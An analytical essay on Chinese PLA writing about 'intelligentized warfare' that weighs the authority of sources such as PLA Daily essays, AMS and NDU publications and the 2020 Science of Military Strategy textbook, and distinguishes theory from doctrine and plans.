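# How Chinese military theorists write about intelligentized warfare

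## Who writes, in what kinds of text, and what the main terms mean

Intelligentized warfare (智能化战争) is the term China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) uses for war in which artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous systems do much of the sensing, deciding and fighting. Chinese officers and military scholars have written about it at length since about 2016, in theory journals, the army's newspaper, textbooks and engineering papers. The PLA has fought no major campaign since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so foreign analysts rely heavily on its publications. In *People’s Liberation Army Operational Concepts*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Burke, Gunness and colleagues call the PLA's operational concepts the best indication of how it would fight.

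That reliance is risky because a colonel's essay and an order from the high command may use the same words, and they look much alike in translation. How much a reader can conclude from a text depends on who wrote and approved it.

### The institutions

The three bodies that matter most here all answer to the Central Military Commission (CMC), the Party organ that commands the PLA. Xi Jinping chairs the CMC.

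The Academy of Military Science (AMS) is the PLA's top research body for military theory. It works for the high command, and Burke and colleagues identify both the AMS and the CMC as sources of operational concepts and doctrine. The AMS also runs laboratories, including one for AI.

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), the PLA's main science and engineering university, trains technical officers and develops military technology. An NUDT engineer who writes about swarms (many cheap unmanned vehicles that coordinate among themselves) usually presents an algorithm or a simulation, and may have no opinion about how the PLA should fight.

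The PLA National Defense University (NDU) trains senior officers, and its books are for teaching them. Its English name is easy to confuse with those of NUDT and the American National Defense University in Washington, which publishes research on the PLA.

AMS and NDU have both published books titled *Science of Military Strategy* (战略学), which adds to the confusion. AMS published the 2013 edition, and its press published one in 2001. NDU published the 2020 edition (SMS 2020), as Mayer (2025) correctly states in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*. English-language writers often credit the 2020 edition to AMS. This error matters because it gives a university textbook the standing of the body that helps write doctrine.

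### Which texts carry authority

Burke and colleagues diagram Chinese military thought as a hierarchy with three levels. The Party leadership controls the top level, the Party's military guiding theory, which runs from Marx and Mao to Xi. The CMC issues the second level, the strategic guidelines, which set out what kind of war the PLA must prepare to win. The CMC and AMS produce the bottom level, operational concepts and doctrine, which connect the principles in the upper levels to ways and means of fighting.

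The diagram leaves out textbooks, journals and newspapers, although they make up most of what foreigners read. One can extend its ranking down to them by asking who backs each kind of text and whom it commits.

| Kind of text | Who stands behind it | Example | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party guidance | Party leadership | Xi's reports to Party congresses | Direction for the whole PLA |
| Strategic guidelines and operations regulations | CMC | The "New Generation Operations Regulations" of 1999 | Binding |
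| Official terminology | AMS | *PLA Military Terminology* (2011) | Authoritative on what words mean |
| Textbooks | AMS or NDU | *Science of Military Strategy* | What officers learn |
| Journal articles | Author and editors | *China Military Science* | Argument among specialists |
| Newspaper essays | Author and editors | *PLA Daily* theory pages | Argument for a wide military readership |

Two of these placements are open to challenge. Mayer would rank SMS 2020 higher, arguing that it marks a "decisive doctrinal turn" and codifies AI as essential to China's strategic outlook. That may be right in a loose sense, since officers who study the book may one day fight by it, but NDU has no authority to give brigades orders.

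*PLA Daily* might also seem to belong higher, because it is the CMC's official newspaper. The researcher Takagi, writing for the American NDU Press (2025), treats it as authoritative and notes that it typically carries four articles on military theory every Tuesday and Thursday. The translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, an essay the newspaper published in January 2025, adds that editors review the newspaper's contents for alignment with military and Party positions.

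Such review rules out open dissent, but it does not turn an essay into policy. The best evidence is that the essayists disagree with one another, which would not happen if editors printed only settled policy. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021) reviews 52 Chinese articles from October 2017 to December 2020, three-quarters of them from outlets affiliated with the PLA, and finds differing opinions on the nature, conduct and implications of intelligentized warfare.

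The order of the last two rows is the least certain part of the table, because a newspaper essay by a serving general could easily carry more weight than a journal article by a junior lecturer.

### Mechanized, informatized, intelligentized

PLA authors divide modern war into three stages. In *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, Iida traces the reasoning for the first two to the 2013 *Science of Military Strategy*, whose AMS authors name materials, energy and information as the essential elements of war. In mechanized warfare (机械化战争), the winner uses materials and energy to destroy people and equipment. In informatized warfare (信息化战争), information becomes critical. Networks link the services for joint operations, and a cyberattack can paralyse the enemy's chain of command. For the third stage, intelligentized warfare, Iida quotes Li Shijiang and two co-authors at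 NDU, who define it as a form of war based primarily on AI technologies and methods.

An air defence battery guarding a port shows the difference.

- **Mechanized.** The battery has a radar, launchers and a crew. It fires at aircraft that its own radar detects, and orders arrive by voice. The number and range of its missiles largely settle how well it does.
- **Informatized.** Data links join the battery to distant radars, ships and aircraft, so it can fire at a target its own radar has never picked up. Officers read the shared picture and assign the targets. Jamming the links may now hurt the defence as much as bombing the launchers.
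- **Intelligentized.** Software merges the sensor reports, identifies the threats, matches a missile to each and, within limits that officers set beforehand, launches.

The example is close to what some Chinese authors describe. Yuan Yun and colleagues at AMS, whose 2019 essay Iida summarises, single out air and missile defence as tasks where machines should hold command authority, because people react too slowly. Even for these tasks, they would keep humans in direct command when the political stakes are high.

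PLA authors disagree about how sharply intelligentized warfare breaks from informatized warfare, the stage before it. Li Shijiang's group expects a military revolution on the scale of gunpowder or the steam engine. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the PLA's infantry college call intelligentized warfare the highest form of informatized warfare, which makes it more the final phase of that stage than a new one.

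The stages also overlap in practice. In 2017 Xi said the PLA should basically complete mechanization by 2020, so authors were theorising about the third stage while the first was still officially unfinished. The guidelines that bind the PLA changed more slowly than the essays did. According to Wuthnow's lecture slides, *PLA Systems Attack*, the strategic guidelines of 2014 and 2019 both direct the PLA towards informatized local wars. China's government also wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that war was evolving towards informatized warfare and that intelligentized warfare was "on the horizon".

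### What Xi told the Party congresses

The general secretary delivers a report to each Party congress, held every five years. *Xi’s CCP congress speech indicates a major push towards military intelligentisation* (The Strategist, 2022) calls the report a "highly official statement" of the Party. Any mention of intelligentized warfare in these reports belongs in the top row of the table.

The first came on 18 October 2017, when Xi called on the PLA to 加快军事智能化发展, "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". In the bilingual text published by CSIS, a think tank in Washington, the phrase appears in a sentence on combat readiness, just before the words on joint operations. The English version translates it as "speed up development of intelligent military" and informatization as "IT application", so someone who read only the English could miss both terms.

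Pollpeter and Kerrigan distinguish military intelligentization from intelligentized warfare. The first covers any military use of AI, including logistics and training, while the second tends to mean the use of AI in war itself. Xi used the wider term in 2017. At the next congress, in October 2022, he told the PLA to study the characteristics of "informatized and intelligent warfare" and the laws that govern it, and to speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities.

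Takagi's article for NDU Press dates Xi's mention of intelligentization to the 2022 congress. That is the right date for his phrase about intelligentized warfare, but the Chinese text of 2017 shows that he had mentioned intelligentization itself five years earlier.

In a 2022 instruction, Xi told the PLA to study both informatized and intelligentized warfare. This gave the subject top-level backing but left the content of the theory open.

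### System confrontation and systems destruction warfare

Much writing on intelligentized warfare assumes an older theory of how modern wars work. *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (Engstrom 2018), another RAND study, gives the fullest account of that theory in English. Engstrom used Chinese newspapers, journals, white papers and, above all, military books, including *Science of Joint Operations* (2009), *Lectures on the Science of Joint Campaigns* (2012) and the AMS *Science of Military Strategy* (2013).

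In this theory, system confrontation (体系对抗) means that war is fought between whole networks of forces, and a duel between two ships or two divisions matters only for its effect on the networks. Systems destruction warfare (体系破击战) is the corresponding way to win, in which one side paralyses the other's network. The enemy then "loses the will and ability to resist", even if most of its troops are still alive.

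PLA authors call such a network an operational system (作战体系). Most of them give it five parts:

- a command system, which directs the rest;
- a reconnaissance intelligence system, which finds targets and tracks them;
- a firepower strike system of aircraft, missiles, ships and ground forces;
- an information confrontation system, which attacks enemy networks and defends its own;
- a support system for supply, equipment and communications.

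Some authors divide an operational system into four parts and others into seven, but the functions are the same. The PLA would assemble the system for a particular conflict and tailor it to the enemy. In peacetime only pieces of it exist, such as the reconnaissance intelligence system and parts of the command structure.

To attack an enemy's operational system, planners first look for bottlenecks by estimating how much the whole system depends on each part. Engstrom finds four kinds of target in the Chinese literature, in rough order of importance.

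1. **The flow of information.** Strikes on data links and key network sites cut the parts off from one another. The links that feed the command system appear to matter most. A missile battery in this condition may be undamaged and still useless.
2. **The essential elements.** These are the capabilities that the system cannot do without, such as command and control, reconnaissance and firepower. The Chinese books are vague on the details, possibly because the subject is sensitive.
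3. **The architecture.** Here the attacker goes after the physical nodes of a whole network, for instance every site through which the enemy commands its forces. This takes a great many successful precision strikes.
4. **Timing and tempo.** Every operational system repeats a cycle of reconnaissance, control, attack and evaluation. Suppose the attacker destroys a launcher just before its firing order arrives. The enemy must notice the loss, find another launcher and begin the cycle again.

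The means can be physical or electronic. The US Army's *PLA Systems Warfare* gives tactical examples such as striking radars with heavy rocket artillery, attacking command networks with electronic warfare, and deceiving enemy leaders.

None of this needs AI, and most of it predates the current interest in AI. Engstrom traces the idea to the 1991 Gulf War and the 1999 Kosovo War, two American-led campaigns that PLA authors studied closely. In Kosovo the coalition paralysed Yugoslavia's operational system while leaving its army relatively intact, which showed that victory no longer required annihilating the enemy. The 2001 *Science of Military Strategy* already discussed paralysing an enemy's system, and the term "system confrontation" was widely used by the mid-2000s. Burke and colleagues describe the PLA's later interest in big data and AI as supporting an evolved version of the same approach.

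The older theory also has more official support than the newer one. China's government wrote of prevailing in "system-vs-system operations" in its 2015 defence white paper. *Science of Joint Operations* goes further and calls systems destruction warfare a core part of the PLA's strategic guidelines, though the text of those guidelines is not public. So when an author proposes using AI to find and strike the enemy's key nodes, the idea of striking nodes may be based on official guidance, while the use of AI is the author's own suggestion.

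Engstrom warns that even these older books describe many systems that are aspirational. For example, they include early-warning satellites in the reconnaissance system, a capability China did not yet have in 2018.

### Telling plan, doctrine and theory apart

A plan specifies forces, tasks, times and resources. A plan to blind the port's air defences would specify which rocket brigade fires at which radar, at what hour and with how many rounds, and which unit jams the data links at the same time. Doctrine is more general guidance on how to fight that the proper authority formally issues and the force must follow. The CMC's operations regulations of 1999 were doctrine in this sense. Theory is non-binding argument about what war will be like or how an army should prepare for it.

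A reader can classify a text by first checking whether it names specific forces and times and, if it doesn't, whether it was formally issued. A text that meets neither test is theory, even if it comes from an official publisher.

PLA doctrine takes effect only when it is formally issued. Burke and colleagues list the PLA's generations of doctrine since the 1960s and describe the fifth, which belonged to the guidelines of 2004, as "developed but not formally issued". The PLA had therefore written new doctrine that was not in force. Intelligentized warfare was at an earlier stage when Pollpeter and Kerrigan surveyed it. They concluded that the PLA had yet to reach an official understanding of the concept's fundamental attributes, and that it would apparently need one before it could develop doctrine.

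The test covers only open journals. Armies keep their war plans secret, and Engstrom allows that the PLA may also withhold conceptual advances it considers too sensitive to publish. The absence of a plan from the journals is therefore weak evidence that no plan exists.

Engineering papers need extra care because they can look like plans. An author who simulates forty drones attacking a radar site has to specify numbers, tasks and timings, often to the second. But no unit has received orders to carry out the attack, and the drones may exist only in the software.

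## Theory essays in China Military Science and PLA Daily

### Lessons from a board game

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Within weeks *China Military Science*, the AMS journal, published a summary of a workshop on the match and "the Intelligentization of Military Command and Decision-Making". Elsa Kania (2017), in *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare*, counts the workshop among several high-level meetings prompted by the match, and argues that a game, rather than a war, had shaped the PLA's early thinking about AI. Pang Hongliang of NDU had already announced the dawn of an intelligentized military revolution in *PLA Daily* that January, before the match.

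The workshop's title links Go to command, and influential PLA strategists made the same connection. Kania reports that they saw the match as proof that AI could play an integral part in wartime decisions, because Go requires analysis and planning comparable to that required in war. In January 2017, Yuan Yi published an article titled "Will Artificial Intelligence Command Future Wars?"

The game of Go lacks most of what makes command difficult. Both players see every stone, they take turns, the rules never change and nobody disputes the final score. A commander sees only part of the enemy's force, including some decoys, and may not know for days whether a strike worked.

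The analogy lasted anyway, and Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, found a bolder version in *PLA Daily* articles from 2023. The reasoning was that AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, learned by playing against itself without any human games, so AI should be able to predict future wars without studying past ones. But AlphaZero practised under the real rules of Go, whereas a program that practises war uses rules its programmers wrote, and may become very good at a kind of war that never happens.

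Yuan Yi, Ye Xiongbing and Qin Junfei (2026) similarly concede in *智能时代如何从战争中学习战争* ("How to Learn War from War in the Intelligent Age") that an army can hardly obtain real and detailed data about its opponent in peacetime, and that this limits how well its systems can learn. Yuan Yi is probably the same person who wrote about AlphaGo in 2017.

### Algorithmic warfare

The belief that the side with better algorithms for sensing and deciding will win is called algorithmic warfare (算法战), a term of American origin. In April 2017 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, set up an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven, for the narrow job of getting software to pick out objects in drone video. Bassler and Noon (2021), in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, note the parallel with Work's phrasing, but the Chinese theorists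 they read use the term much more broadly, for warfare that depends on humans and machines working together.

Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, find that Chinese theorists assign each form of war its own kind of supremacy. Mechanized forces fought for superiority in firepower and manoeuvre, and informatized forces fight to know more than the enemy. Once both sides have plenty of information, the advantage passes to whoever acts on it sooner. Theorists call this "supremacy of intelligence" (制智权). A force gains it through better algorithms, through more and better data, and by disturbing the judgment of the people on the other side. Theorists often describe the contest with the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which was devised by the US Air Force colonel John Boyd.

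Liu Zhong, a professor and chief engineer of NUDT's institute of information systems and management, was building aids for commanders before AlphaGo's match. A *People's Daily* headline of December 2015 called the work an "external brain" for command and control. The aids offered advice but left command to a human. Yuan Yun's group at AMS went further in 2019, making a case for machine command in air and missile defence.

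The most sweeping claims came from Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, director of the CMC's Science and Technology Commission, who predicted in March 2017 that AI would change how the PLA organises, equips and fights. "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" he warned. Liu was a senior official responsible for the technology he was discussing, so his remarks carry more weight than a lecturer's essay would, but they contain no instructions that a unit could follow.

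### A year of PLA Daily

Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, examined all roughly 370 military theory articles that *PLA Daily* published in 2023. Of these, 132 refer to intelligentization or the military use of AI.

| Use of AI | Articles | What the authors hope for |
|---|---|---|
| Command decisions | 40 | Faster decisions, forecasts of how a plan will go, timely corrections |
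| Unmanned weapons | 27 | Long missions in deep water or at high altitude, surprise attacks far inside enemy territory |
| Cognitive domain (what the enemy believes and feels) | 14 | Disinformation that fits its target as closely as online advertising does |
| Situational awareness | 10 | Sense made of more sensor data than any staff could read |

The remaining articles include work on training, logistics and weapons development. More articles dealt with command than with unmanned weapons. The survey covers one newspaper in the year after the 2022 Party congress, so it cannot show whether interest in intelligentized warfare was rising.

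Some of the authors expect AI to take over command decisions in three phases:

1. **AI improves human decisions.** A language model studies a large number of ancient wars, and a commander preparing for battle asks it for similar cases.
2. **AI does the planning.** The commander gives guidance, and the model writes the reconnaissance plan, the firing plan or the whole operational plan.
3. **AI runs the battle.** It works through the whole process from planning to combat and dominates decisions on the battlefield.

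Their evidence that AI will reach the third phase is largely exam results. They note that AI had outscored 90 percent of candidates in the US bar exam and 99 percent in the USA Biology Olympiad, and infer that it could well surpass most commanders. Language models have improved greatly since then, and the second phase no longer seems remote. But the scores were always poor evidence for the third, because exam questions have known answers and candidates don't face an opponent trying to deceive them.

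Few authors date such phases. Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng did so in a 2021 book that Puranen and Kukkola summarise. They expected AI to handle routine tasks such as intelligence analysis until about 2030, and autonomous drones to fight increasingly without human direction around the 2050s. Later, at an unspecified time, they expected artificial general intelligence to command whole formations. Official sources give no date for the full arrival of intelligentized warfare.

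### The doubts, and a reply

The *PLA Daily* authors know many of the objections. Machine learning usually needs labelled examples, but few are available from war. Reconnaissance and intercepted communications produce masses of unlabelled data. Camouflage and decoys mix false data with real data, and an enemy may also deliberately contaminate it. Several authors conclude that methods that succeed in speech recognition or autonomous driving have limits in military operations.

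The theorists also worry about control. An unmanned weapon might act against its operator's intentions, or start a war with an unintended first strike. Operations might move faster than political leaders can decide, so that a crisis escalates on its own. Some authors add that AI has no empathy and does not understand the laws of war, and they want a human to stay in the loop. By contrast, NDU's Pang Hongliang argued in 2018 that robotic forces would make escalation easier to manage. He imagined great powers fighting limited wars mostly with machines, at sea or in deserts, but he also expected wars to become more frequent as they became cheaper.

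The complaint that a language model cannot take in new information in real time was true of ChatGPT in 2023 but is now outdated. The complaint about deception has held up much better, because an enemy can still try to deceive an improved model.

Takagi explains the theorists' continued support for AI with a slogan: first-class armies design wars, and second-class armies respond to them. The theorists accept that today's AI has flaws, but argue that enough data and a large enough model may turn quantity into quality, a change that Friedrich Engels, Marx's co-author, described as a general law. They expect AI then to create a new form of war in which the old problems no longer matter. One comparison is with early twentieth-century London, where nobody knew how to clear the manure of 300,000 horses until the motor car removed the problem.

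This comparison fails on the most important doubt, which is about getting reliable data on the enemy. The car removed the manure by replacing the horse, but AI does not remove the need for reliable data, and a force that leaves more decisions to algorithms needs it even more. Faster warfare also increases the fear of runaway escalation.

The slogan itself is harder to dismiss, and Takagi gives one historical case against it and one for it. In the 1920s the Italian strategist Giulio Douhet designed a war that bombers would win alone by terrorising civilians. He was wrong. In the Second World War no country surrendered because of bombing alone, and defenders developed radar and anti-aircraft guns. Also in the 1920s, German officers designed a war around the tank while tanks were still primitive. In 1940 they defeated France, which had more and better tanks but used them to support infantry.

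Both were designs, so design alone cannot explain why one succeeded and the other failed. Takagi argues that theories fail when they expect a single technology to win alone. The opponent matters too. France had not changed its theory of war since 1918 and could not respond in time. Puranen and Kukkola report that the PLA's theorists regard the United States as the leader in intelligentized warfare, so they can hardly count on facing an opponent that unprepared. If the Americans are also designing the next war, the slogan is no reason to expect the Chinese design to win.

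### How the essays of late 2026 argue

These theorists also take a theory of history from Engels. A *PLA Daily* essay that People's Daily Online reposted in October 2026, *把握军事智能化发展时与势* ("Grasping the Timing and Trend of Military Intelligentization"), opens with a quotation from him. The 2013 *Science of Military Strategy*, as quoted by Puranen and Kukkola, paraphrases Engels as saying that warfare evolves "as a reflection of material reality". Someone who accepts this can conclude, without evidence from any battle, that if AI is transforming the economy, it must also transform war.

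Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng (2026), in *把握作战体系智能化演进特征* ("Grasping the Features of the Intelligentized Evolution of Operational Systems"), reason in this way without quoting Engels. Their essay of 12 November divides the future into three stages. First, the PLA adds AI to its existing structure until that structure holds the AI back. It then rebuilds the structure, with flatter command and partial autonomy. Finally, the system senses, decides and adapts by itself. Each stage produces a contradiction that drives the next, which is how Marxist writers commonly explain history. The essay gives no dates and no test for telling which stage the PLA has reached.

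In *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革* ("Understanding the Transformation of Cognition in Intelligentized Warfare"), published on 24 November, Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng (2026) argue mainly by contrasting old and new war. Every main heading has the form "from this to that". They write that commanders used to piece together scraps of intelligence, but algorithms will now filter the noise from large volumes of it. Commanders will also settle for a satisfactory plan while the odds keep changing, instead of looking for the best one as they used to.

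The essay describes older warfare somewhat inconsistently. In one passage, the commander guesses from fragmentary reports, and accident plays a large part. In another, the commander faces so few variables that experience is generally enough to find the best plan. Each description makes intelligentized warfare look like an advance on a particular point, but no real commander could have been in both positions. The essay cites no battle, exercise or experiment to support either description.

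Zhang and Meng assign judgments of quality to the human brain and judgments of quantity to the machine. The machine sorts signals and calculates odds, which leaves the human free for strategy, values and creative thought. By the end of the essay, however, the machine is also doing creative work, proposing plans that the commander has never considered. Zhang and Meng don't say how a commander should decide whether to trust those plans.

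Sheng and colleagues describe a human role that changes over time. Humans first approve each step ("in the loop"), then supervise and intervene ("on the loop"), and may finally stand outside the loop, having written the rules beforehand. They recognize the danger and want engineers to test a system's stability before anyone fields it. They also want a system with low confidence in its answer to hand the decision to a human. That handoff is a sensible safeguard against confusion, but it would help less against deception, since a good decoy produces a wrong answer with high confidence.

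The 3 November essay by Yuan Yi and two co-authors comes closest to offering evidence. They argue that wartime learning will decide intelligentized wars, much as speed of movement and fire decided mechanized ones. They cite recent local wars in which the two sides repeatedly cracked each other's drone and counter-drone methods and upgraded their own, but they don't name the wars. They also make a usable proposal, to find out when and how enemy platforms receive software updates and obstruct them. This is a version of systems destruction warfare aimed at the enemy's ability to learn.

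They also write that the longer a war lasts, the stronger the strong become and the weaker the weak. Nine days later Sheng's group published almost the same sentence. Neither essay supports the claim with a case, so the second does not confirm the first. If anything, the drone contests that Yuan's group describes suggest the opposite, because an advantage does not accumulate when the enemy keeps countering it.

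On 17 November the newspaper published Li Shuwu's (2026) *智能化技术赋能军事理论转化运用* ("Intelligent Technology Enables the Conversion and Use of Military Theory"), which proposes using AI to close the gap between essays and practice. A software platform would break a broad theory into standard frameworks and indicators, match these to tasks in training, command or support, test them in simulation and collect feedback from the troops. The platform would deliver each unit the part it needs, so theory would no longer pass down through every level of command.

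Li includes a step for evaluating and approving theories but names no body to carry it out, a serious omission if any of them is to become doctrine. Li also does not follow any theory through the process to show that it works. The essay is still useful evidence that *PLA Daily* essays do not already determine what units do, because if they did, nobody would need to design such a process.

A shorter comment of 25 November supports that reading. In *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* ("Striving to Be First on the Intelligentized Track"), Zhang Xicheng (2026) complains that some unnamed units have received new equipment but still plan by old habits and use intelligent platforms with a mechanized-war mindset. Zhang calls advanced equipment without shared data or trained people scattered "technological ornaments". The subtitle of a RAND review, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*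 (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), also focuses on integration.

Xia Wenxiang and Gao Youbin (2026) also used the contrast of old and new, applying it to military administration in *提升智能化条件下战略管理质效* ("Improving Strategic Management under Intelligentized Conditions") on 26 November. None of the November bylines gives the author's rank or post, so readers cannot tell whether an author is, for example, a brigade commander or a college lecturer.

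### What such writing is worth

Bassler and Noon rightly call the theorists' writings "not authoritative", and the essays of November 2026 give no reason to change that verdict. They also observed in 2021 that the PLA had adopted no definition of intelligentization, let alone a formal plan. The place to check whether it still lacks a definition is the new edition of the PLA's official terminology, which China Military Online was publicising around the end of November 2026.

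These essays may still deserve attention because of how the PLA makes strategy. According to Puranen and Kukkola, the strategic guidelines begin from a judgment about the prevailing form of war. The leadership makes that judgment, so an author who argues that the form of war is changing is arguing about a premise of the next guidelines.

The dates fit this account fairly well. The AlphaGo workshop took place by April 2016. That August, the CMC's Joint Staff Department called for the use of AI in joint command, and Xi took up intelligentization the following year. Guo Yuandan (2026) reported for *Global Times*, in *国防支出首提“智能化”,专家解读*, that in March 2026 a military spokesman named intelligentization among the priorities for defence spending for the first time. An expert Guo cited added that the PLA had only just started building intelligentized forces.

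The sequence does not prove that the leadership took the idea from the theorists. After October 2017, every ambitious author had a reason to write on a subject Xi had endorsed, and much of the later output may simply be following him. The essays are therefore a better guide to what the PLA will give money and attention to than to how it will fight.

Bassler and Noon inferred from the earlier essays that intelligentization "clearly seeks" highly centralized decision-making, and they urged the United States to look for ways to exploit it. Kania had also expected AI to appeal to commanders who dislike delegating. Sheng's group and Zhang and Meng now recommend the reverse, with many small nodes that make their own decisions under common rules and keep working after the enemy hits a headquarters. Neither the earlier essays nor the new ones bind the PLA, so an American planner who treated either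 as settled could prepare for the wrong kind of opponent.

All of these essays are theory, not plans or doctrine. None assigns a force to a target at a given time, and no military authority issued any of them as guidance. Sheng's group proposes a compulsory handover to a human when the machine's confidence is low. This safeguard is specific enough to become doctrine if the CMC wrote it into its operations regulations, but until then officers are not required to follow it.

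## The 2020 textbook Science of Military Strategy

*Science of Military Strategy* teaches PLA officers how to plan and conduct war at the strategic level. Officers can ignore an essay in *PLA Daily*, but those who attend NDU will probably have to study this book, because earlier editions were on the curriculum. NDU trains commanders from senior colonel (the rank just below major general) upwards.

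### A second revision

Joel Wuthnow of the US National Defense University compared the 2020 edition with its predecessor in *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* (China Brief, 2021). China's National Defense University published an edition in 2015 and revised it in May 2017 and August 2020. Lieutenant General Xiao Tianliang, a deputy commandant of the university, led the drafting team each time. One to three specialists wrote each chapter, and the team coordinated the chapters to make the book coherent. *PLA Daily* essayists contradict one another, so the textbook is better evidence than their essays of what an institution is willing to teach.

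The 2020 edition has 452 pages, only ten more than the 2017 edition, and is divided into the same three parts. The first deals with strategy in general terms, the second with subjects such as deterrence, crises and the conduct of war, and the third with the development of each service. The only new chapter is about joint logistics.

The authors explain in a postscript that they revised the book partly to "better adapt to the major trend in the form of warfare", by which they mean the shift from informatization to intelligentization. They also mention recent military reforms and new strategic guidelines that the CMC has not published. Wuthnow thinks the authors probably saw the guidelines or other non-public material and based some of their judgments on it. This is the best reason to take the book more seriously than an ordinary textbook.

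Most readers outside China know the book through an English translation from the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a research body of the US Air Force. On its web page for the translation, *In Their Own Words*, the institute warns that an automated engine produced the text and that readers should expect "inconsistencies and errors". Readers interested in AI face a particular risk because English uses "intelligence" for both 智能, the ability to think, and 情报, information about an enemy. A search of the translation for "intelligence" may therefore return passages about reconnaissance.

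The same page calls the book a "capstone document" on China's current military strategy. In the American military, a capstone publication is at the top of official doctrine, so the label could mislead an American officer. Wuthnow more accurately describes the book as doctrinal teaching material but not doctrine "per se".

### What the book teaches about intelligentization

The quotations here are Wuthnow's own translations from the Chinese, in which "informationized" means informatized.

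The main passage on the form of war is in Chapter 10, which covers war planning. A new section there describes the "rapid development of military intelligentization" and says that the "intelligentized features of informationized local wars" are becoming steadily more apparent. This wording treats intelligentization as a feature of wars that are still informatized. The postscript goes further by describing a shift from informatized to intelligentized war, but it presents the shift as a trend still under way.

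The most important change on command is in Chapter 13, where *Science of Military Strategy* states that the "basic operational form" has changed from integrated joint operations to multi-domain integrated joint operations (多域一体化联合作战). The basic operational form is the PLA's judgment about the dominant way of fighting, and one basis for the strategic guidelines. Wuthnow describes the new form as an "advanced stage" of joint operations, with close coordination across land, sea, air, space, cyberspace, the electromagnetic spectrum and the cognitive domain.

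Marcus Clay and Roderick Lee, who published their own comparison of the two editions in January 2022, object that the term appears without a clear definition. Wuthnow's description doesn't fully answer them. Suppose a missile battery, a jamming unit and a cyber team defend a port together. The list of domains covers all three, but the older term would have covered them too. To tell the two forms apart, an officer would need to know who commands the three units, or what they can now do together that they couldn't before.

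Chapter 10 also has a new section on wartime political work, the Communist Party's work on the thinking and organization of the troops. The authors argue that psychological warfare and enemy attempts to encourage defections have become "increasingly intense" in informatized and intelligentized wars. They want the PLA to explore a new model that combines political work with information and network operations and makes more active use of the Chinese social media platforms WeChat and Weibo. The section uses intelligentization to argue for firm control over what soldiers think, which the Party already wanted.

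Most of the chapters on the services now list intelligentization as a requirement for developing new capabilities. The 2017 chapter on the navy discussed mechanized and informatized equipment, and the 2020 version adds that the navy needs to make progress in researching and developing "intelligentized equipment". The logistics chapter calls for "unmanned and intelligentized support capabilities". These passages describe what the services should acquire and do not show that they already have it.

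*Science of Military Strategy* does not directly assess China's position, but it says the navy still needs to develop intelligentized equipment, so China is presumably not yet at the level the textbook calls for. Xu Qiliang, then a vice-chairman of the CMC, was more direct in a text quoted in Pekingnology's *Once-in-a-generation change in PLA guidelines*. He wrote that intelligent military systems were "budding" internationally and that the PLA had to keep up with the times.

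### Over 1,200 edits

Clay and Lee compared the 2017 and 2020 editions and found over 1,200 edits, or between two and three a page. The book gained a chapter but only ten pages, so much of the new wording must have replaced older wording. In this table, the changes to the condition of war and to technology traps come from Clay and Lee, and the rest come from Wuthnow.

| Subject | 2017 edition | 2020 edition |
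|---|---|---|
| Condition of war | Informatization alone | Informatization is no longer the only one |
| Basic operational form | Integrated joint operations | Multi-domain integrated joint operations |
| Technology traps set by stronger powers | A warning against them | No warning |
| Naval equipment | Mechanized and informatized | "Intelligentized equipment" as well |
| Major types of war operation | Eight | Ten |

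Clay and Lee also report a formula for how the three stages of military development relate, in which mechanization is the foundation, informatization is the lead and intelligentization is the direction. Taken literally, this means that informatization still comes first today and that the PLA is heading toward intelligentization.

Xu similarly wanted the three processes to develop together, with mechanization and informatization improving along the way, but he made intelligent science and technology the "leading factor" in innovation. The textbook is, if anything, more cautious on this point than Xu, one of the PLA's most senior officers.

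The most intriguing edit is the deletion of a warning about technology traps. A stronger power sets such a trap by advertising an ambitious weapon so that a rival will waste money trying to match or counter it. Chinese writers often cite the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme of the 1980s, which they believe drew the Soviet Union into ruinous spending. The deletion suggests that the textbook's writers no longer suspect AI of being a trap.

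But the warning may instead have been deleted because it had become awkward. The 2017 revision came out in May, five months before Xi told the Party congress to accelerate military intelligentization. After that speech, a warning that fashionable foreign technology might be a trap could have looked like criticism of Xi. The deletion fits this explanation and a real change of mind equally well.

### What an edit can show

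Comparing two editions is still better than reading one. Much of any PLA textbook is standard political language, so a reader who sees only the 2020 text can easily mistake an old phrase for a new idea. The comparison works unusually well here because the same general led both revisions and the structure hardly changed.

The textbook records what NDU decided to teach differently, but not its reasons. At least three pressures besides military judgment shape the text.

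First, censorship limits what the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* can include. Its postscript confirms that new strategic guidelines exist, but the book cannot print them. As with the open journals, details may be missing only because they are secret.

Political ritual, by contrast, adds words that may mean little. Xi's endorsement could explain why intelligentization appears in most of the service chapters. One way to check is to ask whether the advice would differ without the word. The demand for intelligentized naval equipment at least calls for research. But where the textbook only adds "intelligentized" to "informatized" in describing modern war, its advice may be unchanged.

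NDU also knows that foreigners read the book, so some passages may be there to impress or reassure them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that critics may dismiss Beijing's public statements as "cheap talk", and it considers high-level plans poor indicators of how AI develops in practice. There is less reason to suspect the textbook than a speech, because any deception in it would also mislead NDU's own commanders. But vague optimism about AI would do them little harm and could still impress foreign readers.

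The number of edits does not measure how much the book changed, because a substituted word and a new section each count as one edit.

### Decisive turn or abstract additions?

Mayer reads SMS 2020 as a decisive turn in doctrine that makes intelligentized warfare the "dominant paradigm of future conflict", and as a "roadmap" for transforming the PLA. Clay and Lee call the book's additions on intelligentization abstract and find no concrete war plan in it.

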